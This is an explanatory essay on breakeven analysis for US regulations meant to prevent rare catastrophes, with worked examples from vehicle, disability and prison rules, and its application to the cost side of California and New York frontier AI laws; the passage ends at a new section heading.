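# Breakeven analysis for regulations meant to prevent catastrophes, and its use for frontier AI rules

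## Why regulators compare costs with benefits, and what they do when a benefit has no price

Breakeven analysis is a way of judging a regulation when nobody can credibly quantify its benefits. An analyst adds up what the rule will cost, then calculates how large the benefit must be to equal that cost. The result, called the breakeven value, may be a sum of money, a number of deaths prevented or a reduction in the probability of a disaster. Officials then judge whether the rule is likely to deliver that much. US agencies have used the method for rules against terrorism, financial crises and prison rape. The method also clearly suits rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models), because the worst harms those rules aim to prevent have not happened yet, so there is no record from which to estimate their frequency.

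Breakeven analysis is part of cost-benefit analysis, the practice of expressing a policy's good and bad effects in money, as far as possible, so that officials can compare them. Cost-benefit analysis became a general duty for US agencies in 1981, when President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 directed them to regulate only if the benefits outweighed the costs (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi 2026, *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*). President Clinton replaced that order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which is still in force. It allows an agency to adopt a rule only after "a reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs". "Justify" is looser than "outweigh", and the same sentence includes the caveat that some costs and benefits are hard to quantify. President Obama restated the duty in Executive Order 13563 (2011), which also lets agencies consider values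 such as human dignity and fairness.

Many people first saw cost-benefit analysis as a brake on regulation. According to Stuart Shapiro, a former White House regulatory analyst cited in The New Republic's *The Peak of Trump’s Fact-Free Vendetta Against Regulation*, it came to support stricter rules as economists got better at measuring benefits. Whether an analysis favors a rule therefore depends a good deal on which benefits economists can price.

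### The impact analysis and the office that reviews it

An agency compares costs with benefits in a regulatory impact analysis. The agency explains why a rule is needed, describes what would happen without one (the baseline), sets out alternatives, and estimates the costs and benefits of each. The alternative with the largest net benefits (benefits minus costs) does the most for social welfare, if the agency has priced everything important.

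An agency must write a full analysis for any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or to materially harm a sector of the economy, jobs, the environment, public health or state and local governments. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, issues the guidance on these analyses, and its answers to agencies' common questions explain that the $100 million test applies to a rule's effect in any one year. President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023 through Executive Order 14094. President Trump has since revoked that order, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* records, and the threshold is $100 million again.

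The analysis goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of OMB. Every significant regulation needs OIRA's approval, which is based on the regulation's cost-benefit analysis, according to Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022). OIRA's staff also check that a rule fits the president's priorities, as Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* notes.

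For decades, independent agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were not subject to this review. It therefore missed many rules meant to prevent catastrophes, including many on financial stability and reactor safety. President Trump extended the review to most of these agencies in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215. Ballotpedia lists the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors and its Open Market Committee as the exceptions.

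### Putting a price on a death avoided

Agencies do price some benefits that a newcomer might expect them to leave alone, and the main one is the prevention of death. They use the value of a statistical life. Cass Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, gives the reasoning; Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012. Suppose that people will pay $90, and no more, to be rid of a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying. A hundred thousand such people would together pay $9 million, and removing the risk for all of them would prevent one death on average:

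$90 ÷ (1/100,000) = $9,000,000

That was roughly the standard figure when Sunstein wrote. It has since risen with prices and incomes. The Department of Transportation set its own value at $13.2 million for analyses in 2023 dollars.

The number is a price for a small risk spread over many people, and no agency uses it as the worth of a particular person's life. Much of the evidence comes from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. Sunstein concedes that this evidence is noisy, since a car worker can hardly know the exact risks of the factory floor, and many things besides danger affect the choice of a job. What people would demand to accept a risk may also differ from what they would pay to avoid it, though Sunstein cites research that found the two about equal for risks of death. So even the best-established price in regulation rests on inference. Sunstein treats the ability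 to quantify benefits as a matter of degree.

The standard figure is also harder to apply to catastrophes. It comes from wage studies of workers who accept small personal risks, and those studies include no choices about a single event that might kill millions of people at once. An analyst who multiplies the figure by a very large death toll is therefore applying it well beyond the evidence behind it.

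### Why some benefits stay without a price

In 2014 the Department of Transportation finished a rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. It expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million, and possibly as much as $924 million. The benefits it could price were $265 million to $396 million, with a high-end estimate of $595 million. On the main estimates, costs exceeded those benefits by $150 million to $355 million. The department went ahead anyway, pointing out that many victims of reversing cars are very young children, that the driver is sometimes the child's own parent, and that old and disabled people have unusual difficulty protecting themselves. Cameras also make parking easier, which the department had no way to quantify.

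The camera rule is an easier case because the department knew roughly how many accidents to expect. Often an agency does not know the size of the benefit at all. It may not know how many people a rule on health insurance or water pollution will help, or how much damage the harm would do if it occurred.

Sometimes the missing number is a probability. The benefit of preventing a disaster is roughly the loss multiplied by the reduction in its likelihood, but nobody may know how likely the disaster would be without the regulation. Legal Planet calls this "deep uncertainty" and describes it as a major blind spot of cost-benefit analysis, which relies on probabilities that an analyst can state with reasonable confidence. The article gives the example of climate change, where a tipping point might have disastrous results but no one can say how likely that is.

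In other cases an agency can count the benefit but has no price for it. Sunstein asks whether regulators know what people would pay to protect their privacy online, or to reduce the risk of rape in prison. There is no market in either, and surveys on such questions are hard to trust.

Some people object to putting a price on such benefits at all. Sunstein imagines that wheelchair users would each pay $200 a year to use public bathrooms without help. Granting them that right only to the extent that they would pay for it would miss the point of disability law. The $200 might also understate how much their lives would improve, since willingness to pay is an imperfect measure of welfare. A more radical objection is that dignity and money are different kinds of good, so no sum is equivalent to a loss of dignity. Sunstein accepts that human goods differ in kind but doubts that this frees a regulator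 from valuing them, because anyone who decides for or against the bathrooms has put some value on dignity, stated or not. His reply seems right about what the decision implies, but it doesn't show that the value chosen is a good one.

For catastrophes, the first two problems are the main ones. Pricing the harm is comparatively easy, since agencies can apply the value of a statistical life to deaths, however strained that may be, and market values to wrecked buildings and lost output. But an agency usually doesn't know the probability of the event, has no firm idea how far the rule would lower it, and often doesn't know the scale of the damage either. Sunstein lists the risk of a financial meltdown among the problems of missing knowledge, and says that an attempt to specify costs and benefits there may be speculative, "perhaps preposterously so". The objection to pricing becomes strong again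 only for the most extreme harms, such as human extinction.

Which method an agency can use depends on what it doesn't know. If it can count a benefit but not price it, it can use cost-effectiveness analysis, which divides the cost of each option by the number of injuries or deaths the option would prevent and compares the results. Without a probability, the agency can't calculate the expected number of deaths to divide by. In breakeven analysis, it instead calculates what the probability would have to be for the benefits to equal the costs, then judges whether that probability is plausible.

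### How many rules lack a priced benefit

Each year OMB reports to Congress on the major rules of the previous period. Its *Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulations* (2025) counts 30 major "non-transfer" rules in fiscal 2023. Agencies priced both costs and benefits for 19 of them, only the costs for ten, and only the benefits for one. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) reports that 36.7 percent of the 30 rules "did not quantify either costs or benefits". That percentage refers to the 11 rules for which agencies priced only one side, not to rules with no numbers at all. The article also wrongly defines non-transfer rules as those that affect who receives federal funds. Those are transfer rules, which mostly move money from one group to another and which OMB counts separately.

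Six of the 58 major rules that executive agencies issued in fiscal 2023 had no priced costs or benefits, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Digesting the Federal Government’s Annual Report on the Benefits and Costs* (2025), which used OMB's draft. OMB (2024) reported a much worse record for the three preceding years.

| Fiscal years | Both sides priced | Only costs priced | Only benefits priced | Neither priced |
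|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | 31 | 58 | 3 | 70 |
| 2023 | 19 | 10 | 1 | 6 |

*Counts from OMB, except for the last column, which comes from the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Rules that agencies assessed only as transfers are left out.*

Among rules with a dollar value for costs, benefits or both, the share missing one of the two fell from about two thirds to just over one third. The missing value was nearly always the one for benefits. In the earlier period, 58 rules priced only costs and three priced only benefits; in the later period, the counts were ten and one. A company can tell an agency what new equipment or extra staff will cost, but the benefit of a safety rule is accidents that do not happen, which are harder to price. The Regulatory Review cites a study of education rules that found an even wider gap, with 71 percent of analyses giving a dollar value for costs and 4 percent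 giving one for benefits.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Goodbye to the roaring twenties of regulation?* lists ten rules from fiscal 2023 without priced benefits. Together they cost $1.92 billion a year, much less than the $16.1 billion for the 19 rules with both costs and benefits priced. But OMB's figures leave out most of what independent agencies do. OMB listed 24 of their rules separately and noted that these agencies often estimate the cost of the paperwork a disclosure rule requires, but not the effects of changing how a market works.

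When a benefit has no price, officials may count it as zero and drop a good rule, or treat it as decisive and adopt a bad one. The law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, quoted in The Regulatory Review, think both happen.

### What the budget office tells agencies to do

OMB addresses benefits that have no price in Circular A-4, the guidance on regulatory impact analysis that it issued on 17 September 2003. The Circular describes a method called "threshold" or "break-even" analysis, which calculates how small the unquantified benefits could be, or how large the unquantified costs, before the rule's net benefits fell to zero. The calculation for costs applies when a rule has priced benefits but an unpriced drawback, such as a loss of privacy.

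Two passages in OMB's guidance cover when to use threshold analysis, and the first is stronger. In the introduction, OMB tells agencies that they "should carry out" a threshold analysis if the unquantified effects are likely to be important. In its detailed discussion of benefit-cost analysis, it asks only that they "consider" one, to help decision makers see how much the unpriced factors might matter. An agency could cite the second passage to justify skipping the analysis, and a critic could cite the first in response. Most likely, OMB expects the analysis wherever an unpriced effect could change the decision, but leaves the agency to judge when that is so. Neither passage explains the hardest part, which is how to decide whether the real benefit will reach the threshold.

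The Food and Drug Administration used breakeven analysis in a fairly typical way in 2015, for a rule requiring food facilities to take preventive measures against contamination. Outbreaks are sporadic, and the agency could not forecast how many the rule would prevent. According to The Regulatory Review, it calculated how much the rule would have to reduce illness to justify what companies would spend on it.

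OMB rewrote the guidance in November 2023 and softened this part. In the introduction to *Circular No. A-4* (2023), OMB does not instruct analysts to carry out a threshold analysis, but asks them to present unpriced effects as specifically as they can. In the later passage, "should also consider" became "may also consider". *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) shows that OMB did want unpriced effects to be harder to overlook, since the final version told agencies to put the discussion and summary table of these effects in a prominent place. The new text applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from 1 January 2025, so it had barely come into full use when the next administration withdrew it.

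The 2003 text of Circular A-4, with its stronger "should carry out", returned in February 2025. Some accounts say January because that is when the President ordered the change. President Trump signed Executive Order 14192 on 31 January, according to the official text in the Federal Register, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). Section 6(b) directed OMB's head to revoke the 2023 Circular and reinstate the old one, and OMB did so in a memorandum that the White House lists under 12 February. In March 2026 The Regulatory Review still treated Circular A-4 as the guidance in force.

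The same executive order that restored the guidance also requires agencies to remove ten regulations for each new one and to bring the total added cost of new regulations to "significantly less than zero", as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) explains. That budget counts only costs, which is in tension with the guidance. Even if an agency showed that a rule would pay for itself by preventing a tiny fraction of some disaster, it would still have to offset the rule's cost with savings elsewhere. Fraas and colleagues add that the administration has told agencies to choose which rules to repeal by whether a statute requires them, without regard to benefits and costs.

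Circular A-4 binds federal agencies but not Congress or state legislatures. Congress can pass a law without an impact analysis and can even forbid an agency to weigh costs, as it did in the Clean Air Act, which requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set national air quality standards on health grounds alone. California and New York both enacted frontier AI laws in 2025, and neither had to send OIRA an estimate of what its law would cost or prevent. Analysts, lobbyists and legislative staff can choose to do a breakeven calculation for a state AI bill, but no federal reviewer checks their numbers.

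## How the breakeven value is calculated

A federal agency and a lobbyist would calculate the breakeven value the same way. The form of the calculation depends on which number is unknown. The simplest form gives an amount of money, but a number of victims or a change in probability is often easier to judge.

### The missing benefit as a sum of money

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Evaluation Techniques for Benefits and Costs That Are Difficult to Quantify* gives the simplest case. A water-quality rule costs $105 million a year, and nobody has estimated its benefits in dollars. The rule pays for itself only if cleaner rivers and streams are worth at least $105 million a year.

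If a rule has some priced benefits as well, they cover part of the cost, and the unpriced benefits only have to cover the rest:

X = C − B

C is the cost, B is the value of the priced benefits, and X is the breakeven value, the least that the unpriced benefits must be worth for total benefits to cover the cost.

For the rear-view camera rule, the gap of $150 million to $355 million quoted earlier is too wide a range because it pairs the cost of one type of camera with the benefits of another. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the part of the Department of Transportation that wrote the rule, compared each type's costs with its own benefits in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014) and found a shortfall of $161 million to $315 million. For the cheapest equipment, the shortfall was $281 million or $202 million, depending on how heavily NHTSA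 discounted future benefits.

So NHTSA had calculated X and called it "net impact". It described the unpriced benefits in words but never asked whether they were worth X. Sunstein notes that the department did no formal breakeven analysis, and that it isn't entirely clear what one would have looked like.

### Dividing by uses or victims

Few people have any feel for whether easier parking and the protection of small children are worth $281 million a year. It helps to divide the shortfall by the number of times the benefit occurs, n:

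x = (C − B) / n

NHTSA expected sales of 16 million new vehicles a year and expected 73 percent of them to have cameras by 2018 even without the rule. The rule would therefore add cameras to about 4.3 million vehicles a year, and the shortfall is $37 to $73 per vehicle over its life. Many drivers might pay that much for easier parking alone, but the buyers of these vehicles may value a camera less than most, since they would otherwise have bought a vehicle without one.

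The gap looks very different when it is expressed per child's death avoided. NHTSA expected the rule to prevent 13 to 15 deaths a year, and children under five make up 31 percent of the people killed in such accidents, so perhaps four or five of the deaths prevented would be theirs. If the special value of protecting small children had to fill the whole $281 million gap, preventing each of those deaths would have to be worth $60 million to $70 million more than the standard value of a statistical life, which was then about $9 million. Counting injured children as well would lower that figure. Even so, parking seems more likely to close the gap, although the department put more weight on the children.

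The Department of Justice did a per-unit calculation in 2010 for a rule that required more clear space around toilets, so that wheelchair users could move onto them from the side. Sunstein quotes the result at length. For single-user toilet rooms whose doors open outward, costs exceeded priced benefits by $32.6 million a year, and the department expected disabled people to use the rooms 677 million times a year:

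$32.6 million ÷ 677 million uses = just under 5 cents per use

The rule broke even if users valued their safety, their independence and the avoidance of humiliation at 5 cents per use. Rooms with doors that open inward are more expensive to alter because the doors take up floor space, and far fewer disabled people would benefit. For these rooms, the shortfall was $19.14 million a year for 8.7 million uses, or about $2.20 per use. If the department had pooled the two kinds of room, it would have reported a breakeven value of about 7.5 cents, and readers would not have seen that one part of the rule needed a benefit about 46 times as large per use as the other.

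For the prison rape rule the unit is a victim. In Sunstein's version, which he calls stylised, the rule costs $470 million a year, at least 160,000 prison rapes occur each year, and preventing one is worth $500,000. He concludes that the rule breaks even if it prevents 1,600 rapes, about 1 percent of the total. These numbers don't fit together:

$470 million ÷ $500,000 = 940

That is 0.6 percent of the total. A breakeven value of 1,600 implies about $294,000 per rape, just below the range of $300,000 to $600,000 that Sunstein also mentions.

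The mismatch seems to have arisen because Sunstein combined a value for the worst cases with a count of all cases. In the rule's official analysis, the *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012), the Department of Justice put the annual cost at $468.5 million and the breakeven value at 1,671 fewer victims a year, or about $280,000 per victim. The department used a higher value, $480,000, only for adult victims of the worst category of abuse. The 1,671 covers every category, down to unwanted touching, and most of the categories have much lower values.

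For comparison, the department estimated that 209,400 people were victims of abuse in prisons, jails and juvenile facilities in 2008. It combined two ways of pricing the harm with three ways of estimating how common it was, and the six resulting breakeven values ranged from 1,667 to 2,329 victims a year. The department counted each victim once, however often they were abused, so the number of incidents to prevent would be higher.

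Pooling changes the breakeven number here too. Together, prisons, jails and juvenile facilities had to prevent the abuse of 1,454 people a year to cover their joint cost. When the department made each type of facility cover its own cost, the total was 1,234, because it valued preventing the abuse of a juvenile at about twice as much, on average, as preventing the abuse of an adult. (Police lockups and community facilities account for the rest of the 1,671.) Calculated separately, prisons had to reduce the number of victims by 0.3 percent to break even, jails by 0.6 percent and juvenile facilities by 2.5 percent.

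All these calculations assume, as the department stated, that each further 1 percent reduction costs the same and is worth the same. The department acknowledged that abuse may become more expensive to prevent once the easy cases are gone, but it had no data on this. It thought the assumption was safe because the three types of facility together needed a reduction of at most 1.4 percent. The assumption would be much harder to defend for a rule that had to cut a harm by half.

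### The missing number as a probability

A rule against a rare disaster has no yearly count of victims to reduce. Its benefit is the loss that the disaster would cause, L, multiplied by the cut in the disaster's probability, d. The rule breaks even when d × L equals the cost, so the required cut is

d = C / L

with C − B in place of C if the rule also has priced benefits. Sunstein gives the example of a $5 billion regulation against a financial crisis that would cost $1 trillion:

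$5 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.005

The regulation must lower the probability of a crisis by 0.5 percentage points, or 1 in 200.

A rule's costs can exceed its expected benefits even if the disaster would cost far more than the rule. In another of Sunstein's stylised cases, an agency defends a $900 million requirement for airport scanners partly on the ground that a single attack could cost much more than that. This shows only that C / L is less than 1, so the scanners could break even without preventing an attack that was otherwise certain. If an attack would cost $9 billion, the scanners must lower its probability by 10 percentage points to break even, which is a large reduction.

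To judge whether a cut of a given size is plausible, it helps to split it into the baseline risk, p, and the rule's effectiveness, e, which is the share of that risk that the rule removes:

p × e = C / L

The equation has two unknowns, so its solution is a set of pairs. For the $5 billion regulation and the $1 trillion crisis, these pairs include the following:

| Baseline risk without the rule | Effectiveness needed to break even |
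|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Impossible |
| 0.5% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 2% | 25% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 1% |

*Both the cost and the baseline risk must refer to the same period.*

People who agree on the breakeven value of 0.5 percentage points can still disagree about the rule if they estimate the baseline risk differently. To break even, the rule must remove a twentieth of the risk if the baseline is 10 percent, but half of it if the baseline is 1 percent.

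NRC staff suggest testing an unknown such as effectiveness at its extremes, 0 and 100 percent, to see whether the conclusion changes. For the effectiveness of a whole rule, only the upper extreme is informative, since a rule that achieves nothing can't justify any cost. At 100 percent, the top of the table, the required baseline risk is C / L, the lowest at which the rule can break even. Anyone who thinks the real risk is lower than that can reject the rule without considering how well it would work.

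Percentages and percentage points are easy to confuse here. If the baseline risk is 10 percent, a rule that "reduces the risk by 0.5 percent" lowers it to 9.95 percent. That is a cut of 0.05 percentage points, a tenth of the 0.5 points the regulation needs to break even.

The formula also treats the loss as a single number, although disasters vary in size. L should be the average loss if a disaster happens, with each possible size weighted by its probability. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising policies and projects, calls this calculation "expected value" and warns that ordinary ranges often fail to capture rare, extreme outcomes. Suppose that nine crises in ten would cost $100 billion and the tenth would cost $9.1 trillion. The average loss is $1 trillion. An analyst who used the most likely loss instead would conclude that the regulation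 must cut the risk by 5 percentage points, ten times the correct figure.

Some rules leave the probability of a disaster alone and limit the damage. The benefit is then the expected loss without the rule minus the expected loss with it:

benefit = (p₀ × L₀) − (p₁ × L₁)

The subscript 0 marks values without the rule, and the subscript 1 marks values with it. If a $1 trillion crisis has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, a rule that halves the damage from a crisis is worth $10 billion a year, even if it doesn't make crises less frequent.

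### Matching costs and benefits in time

Sunstein doesn't say whether the $5 billion is a yearly cost or a single payment. If companies pay it every year, the regulation must lower the annual probability of a crisis by 0.5 percentage points to break even. If they pay once and get ten years of protection, the cost is $500 million a year before interest, and the required reduction is 0.05 percentage points.

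Interest complicates this, because analysts count a future sum as worth less than the same sum today. HM Treasury discounts most effects at 3.5 percent a year for the first 30 years, after removing inflation, so that £1,000 in five years' time counts as £842 now. To turn a one-off cost, K, into an equal yearly cost over T years at a discount rate r, the analyst calculates

C = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

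At a 7 percent discount rate, one of the two that NHTSA used, $5 billion spread over ten years becomes $712 million a year. To break even, the regulation then has to lower the probability of a crisis by about 0.07 percentage points a year.

Discounting usually makes safety rules look worse, because their costs tend to come before their benefits. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) describes an imaginary project with an initial cost of £2 million, followed by five years of benefits and running costs. Its net benefit is £858,000 without discounting and £581,000 with it. Under the camera rule, manufacturers pay for the camera in the year they build the vehicle, while the accidents avoided are spread over the vehicle's life. That is why the shortfall for the cheapest equipment was $281 million at a 7 percent discount rate and $202 million at 3 percent.

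The discount rate can largely determine the result when the disaster is decades away. At 3 percent, a loss of $1 trillion in today's prices that would occur in 50 years counts as $228 billion today, so a rule costing $5 billion must lower the probability of the disaster by 2.2 percentage points to break even. At 7 percent, the loss counts as $34 billion, and the required cut is almost 15 points. HM Treasury applies a lower rate of 1.5 percent to effects on life and health. If the whole loss were of that kind, the required cut would be about 1 point.

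When the cost is annual, analysts can turn the formula upside down:

N = L / C

N is the number of years in which the rule must avert one disaster on average. For a rule that costs $5 billion a year, N is 200. This is easier to picture than 0.5 percentage points, but it is easy to misread in two ways. A larger N is easier to meet, because the rule can avert disasters less often and still justify its cost. N also measures the average time between averted disasters, not between the disasters that would happen without the rule. If the rule stops only one disaster in ten, then disasters would have to happen every 20 years without it, not every 200, for the rule to break even.

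Errors arise when the cost and the benefit cover different periods. In the accessible-toilet case, the department converted a total shortfall of $454 million over 54 years into $32.6 million a year, which is consistent with a discount rate of 7 percent. Dividing $454 million by 54 would have ignored interest and given 1.2 cents per use. Dividing $454 million by a single year's uses would have given 67 cents, nearly 14 times the correct answer.

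The same error is harder to spot in a probability. Suppose an expert gives a 10 percent chance of a crisis within ten years, and an analyst compares this with a yearly cost of $5 billion. The analyst concludes from the table that the rule needs to be only 5 percent effective. But a 10 percent chance over a decade is roughly 1 percent a year, so the rule has to prevent almost half of all crises to break even.

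The Department of Justice made this kind of mistake in its prison rape analysis. Most passages correctly give a breakeven value of 1,667 to 2,329 fewer victims a year, which adds up to 25,000 to 35,000 over 15 years. One passage gives the 15-year total as victims "per year". Taken literally, that means the rule would have to prevent 12 to 17 percent of all prison sexual abuse to break even, rather than about 1 percent. *National Standards To Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Prison Rape* (2012), a summary by Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives the correct periods.

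### When some of the costs have no price either

Breakeven analysis also works for an unpriced cost. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* adapts an example of Sunstein's in which a project has benefits of $60 million and priced costs of $55 million, but would kill a thousand sea otters. The $5 million surplus disappears if each otter is worth $5,000. According to the article, the answer may depend on how the question is asked. Officials who balk at $5 million for a thousand otters might react differently if asked whether the average person in a population of ten million would give fifty cents to save one. The second question understates what the money would buy, since fifty cents from each of ten million people would save all thousand otters.

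Many rules have unpriced effects on both sides. Writing U for the unpriced benefits and D for the unpriced costs, the rule breaks even when

U = (C − B) + D

To break even, a rule's unpriced benefits must cover its unpriced costs plus the amount by which its priced costs exceed its priced benefits. A glossary from NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, defines the breakeven point as the value at which unpriced benefits cover the unpriced costs and leave zero net benefits. That definition is correct only if the priced costs and priced benefits are equal.

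When U and D are both unknown, there is no single breakeven value, but an analyst can show how the breakeven value changes with D. If the $5 billion regulation also has unpriced costs of $5 billion a year, perhaps because banks lend less to sound businesses, the required cut in the probability of a crisis doubles to 1 percentage point. If the unpriced costs are $15 billion a year, the required cut is 2 percentage points. Leaving D out is the same as setting it to zero, which makes the rule look better than it is.

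The Department of Justice's prison rape analysis did not put a dollar value on some benefits and costs. The department argued that counting the missing benefits would lower its breakeven values substantially. In a footnote, it acknowledged that higher state and local taxes to pay for the changes might harm the economy, but said it had left this out because it was too hard to predict. Any such harm would raise the breakeven values.

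### Why passing breakeven does not make a rule the best option

A rule that passes breakeven is better than no rule. A cheaper or better-designed rule might still do more good.

Suppose that the $5 billion regulation lowers the yearly probability of a $1 trillion crisis by a full percentage point. It prevents $10 billion in expected losses, for a net benefit of $5 billion a year. Now suppose that a lighter version costs $1 billion and lowers the probability by 0.9 points, for a net benefit of $8 billion. The stricter version is worth its cost compared with no regulation, but not compared with the lighter version, because the additional $4 billion would have to lower the probability by another 0.4 points to break even and lowers it by only 0.1. The same formula works for this comparison if C is the difference in cost and d is the difference in risk reduction.

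British officials use the term "switching value", which covers both comparisons. HM Treasury defines it as the value a key variable would have to reach for an option to stop being value for money. It suggests finding the value that would make the option's net benefit negative and the value that would make another shortlisted option more attractive. In the Treasury's hypothetical project, the initial cost could rise from £2 million to £2.58 million before the net benefit reached zero. For a benefit with no price, the Treasury tells officials to calculate what it would have to be worth and then explain, from past evidence, whether that is likely. Circular A-4, in a passage on uncertainty that Sunstein reproduces, similarly tells agencies to look for "switch points", where net benefits change sign or a different alternative becomes the low-cost one.

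Congress had ordered NHTSA to expand what drivers can see behind them, so only the comparison with alternatives could change the outcome of the camera rule. The agency tested cheaper devices. Drivers with only a warning sensor mostly ignored it, or paused briefly and kept reversing, and extra mirrors gave too small and distorted a view. NHTSA concluded that cameras were both the most effective and the most cost-effective choice, even though their monetized benefits were lower than their costs.

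Rules that each pass a breakeven test on their own can also fail it when combined, if they target the same disaster. For example, two rules might each cost $6 billion a year and target a $1 trillion crisis with a baseline risk of 1 percent a year. Each rule breaks even if it removes 60 percent of the risk, and each might do that on its own. But together they cost $12 billion a year, and eliminating the risk is worth only $10 billion a year. An analyst assessing the second rule therefore has to start from the risk that remains after the first.

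## The cost figure in estimates for frontier AI bills and rules

Published cost figures for frontier AI laws each cover only part of C, the cost in a breakeven calculation, even though companies can price their own staff and equipment. A state fiscal note counts what the government will spend. A federal paperwork estimate counts the hours that companies spend on reports. A full impact analysis should count every important cost, including that of products that reach the market late or never, but legislatures can pass a law without one. An analyst who uses whichever official figure is easiest to find may leave out most of C.

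### What the laws require of developers

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have imposed heavier duties than the frontier AI laws that California and New York have since enacted. It applied at first to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations at a cost above $100 million, according to the Institute for Law and AI's paper *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026). The main duties are summarized in *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill's successor. Before training a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess the risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audit. The bill banned the release of any model that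 posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It also required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were, according to the committee's earlier analysis, *SB 1047*.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure instead. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) describes two tiers of duties. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They face penalties of up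 to $1 million per violation. The law protects employees who report dangers, but it sets no safety standard. Legislators dropped an earlier version's requirement for yearly outside audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk describes a similar division of duties, in which large developers must publish and follow a framework, and all frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report safety incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also file a statement identifying themselves and, if they are privately or closely held, their owners. A new office in the department can issue further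 rules, so nobody can work out the act's full cost from the statute alone.

O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish administrative costs, such as preparing required paperwork, from substantive costs, such as redesigning a product to meet a standard. Most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require is administrative. SB 1047 would have added large substantive costs, which can far exceed administrative ones. In nuclear power, by one estimate O'Keefe and Frazier cite, the premium for quality control and quality assurance is 23 percent of the cost of concrete and 41 percent of the cost of steel.

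The cost of a law also depends on what companies would do without it. SB 53's sponsors told legislators that the bill's requirements were minimal compared with what large developers were already doing voluntarily. If so, C is small, because only additional spending counts. But the same baseline applies to the benefits. A law that requires only what companies already do reduces risk only by stopping them from quietly doing less later. Supporters overstate the law's value if they measure its cost from current practice but credit it with all the safety work companies do. Opponents can make the reverse mistake by counting all of that work as a cost of the law.

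### What a state fiscal note counts

When a bill reaches one of the California legislature's appropriations committees, the committee's staff estimate what the state will have to spend on it. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) reported that the state Department of Justice expected the bill to cost it $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly for eight staff. Another agency expected to spend $2.5 million on planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, but couldn't give a breakdown. The committee also listed costs of unknown size for the courts, the Labor Commissioner and the University of California.

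The estimate doesn't include what developers would spend. It also leaves out the harm the bill might prevent, so it can't include a breakeven calculation. These omissions aren't defects in a document meant to help legislators budget, but a reader who looks up "the cost of SB 53" will find this number first.

The number was also soon out of date. In September legislators moved incident reporting from the attorney general to the Office of Emergency Services, but the Senate's analysis of the final bill repeated the earlier figures. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) gives later figures from the governor's proposed budget: $2.2 million for the Department of Justice in 2026–27 and $2.1 million a year afterwards, plus $618,000 a year for the Office of Emergency Services. The total is $2.8 million in the first year and $2.7 million a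 year after that. The Department of Justice asked for eight positions, the same number as when it expected to handle the incident reports itself.

These sums belong in C because taxpayers bear them. The money for CalCompute, a separate project in the same bill, doesn't belong there unless the analyst also counts what researchers gain from the public cluster. Including only its cost would overstate how much catastrophe prevention the safety rules need to break even.

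Fiscal notes for other AI bills cover different kinds of state spending. An earlier version of AB 1064, a vetoed California bill on chatbots for children, would have created a standards board costing $7.5 million to $15 million a year, as O'Keefe and Frazier note. For AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, legislative staff counted public agencies' own compliance costs. The State Water Resources Control Board said the bill could cost it millions, according to StateScoop's *California’s high-risk-AI bill projected to costs agencies millions, according to report*. A large figure in a fiscal note may therefore come from an expensive regulator or from a state that uses a lot of regulated software, and neither is much help in estimating the cost to private companies.

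New York's law includes a provision to defray the Department of Financial Services' cost of running the disclosure system, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. If the money comes from developers, an analyst who adds their payments to the department's budget counts it twice.

### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

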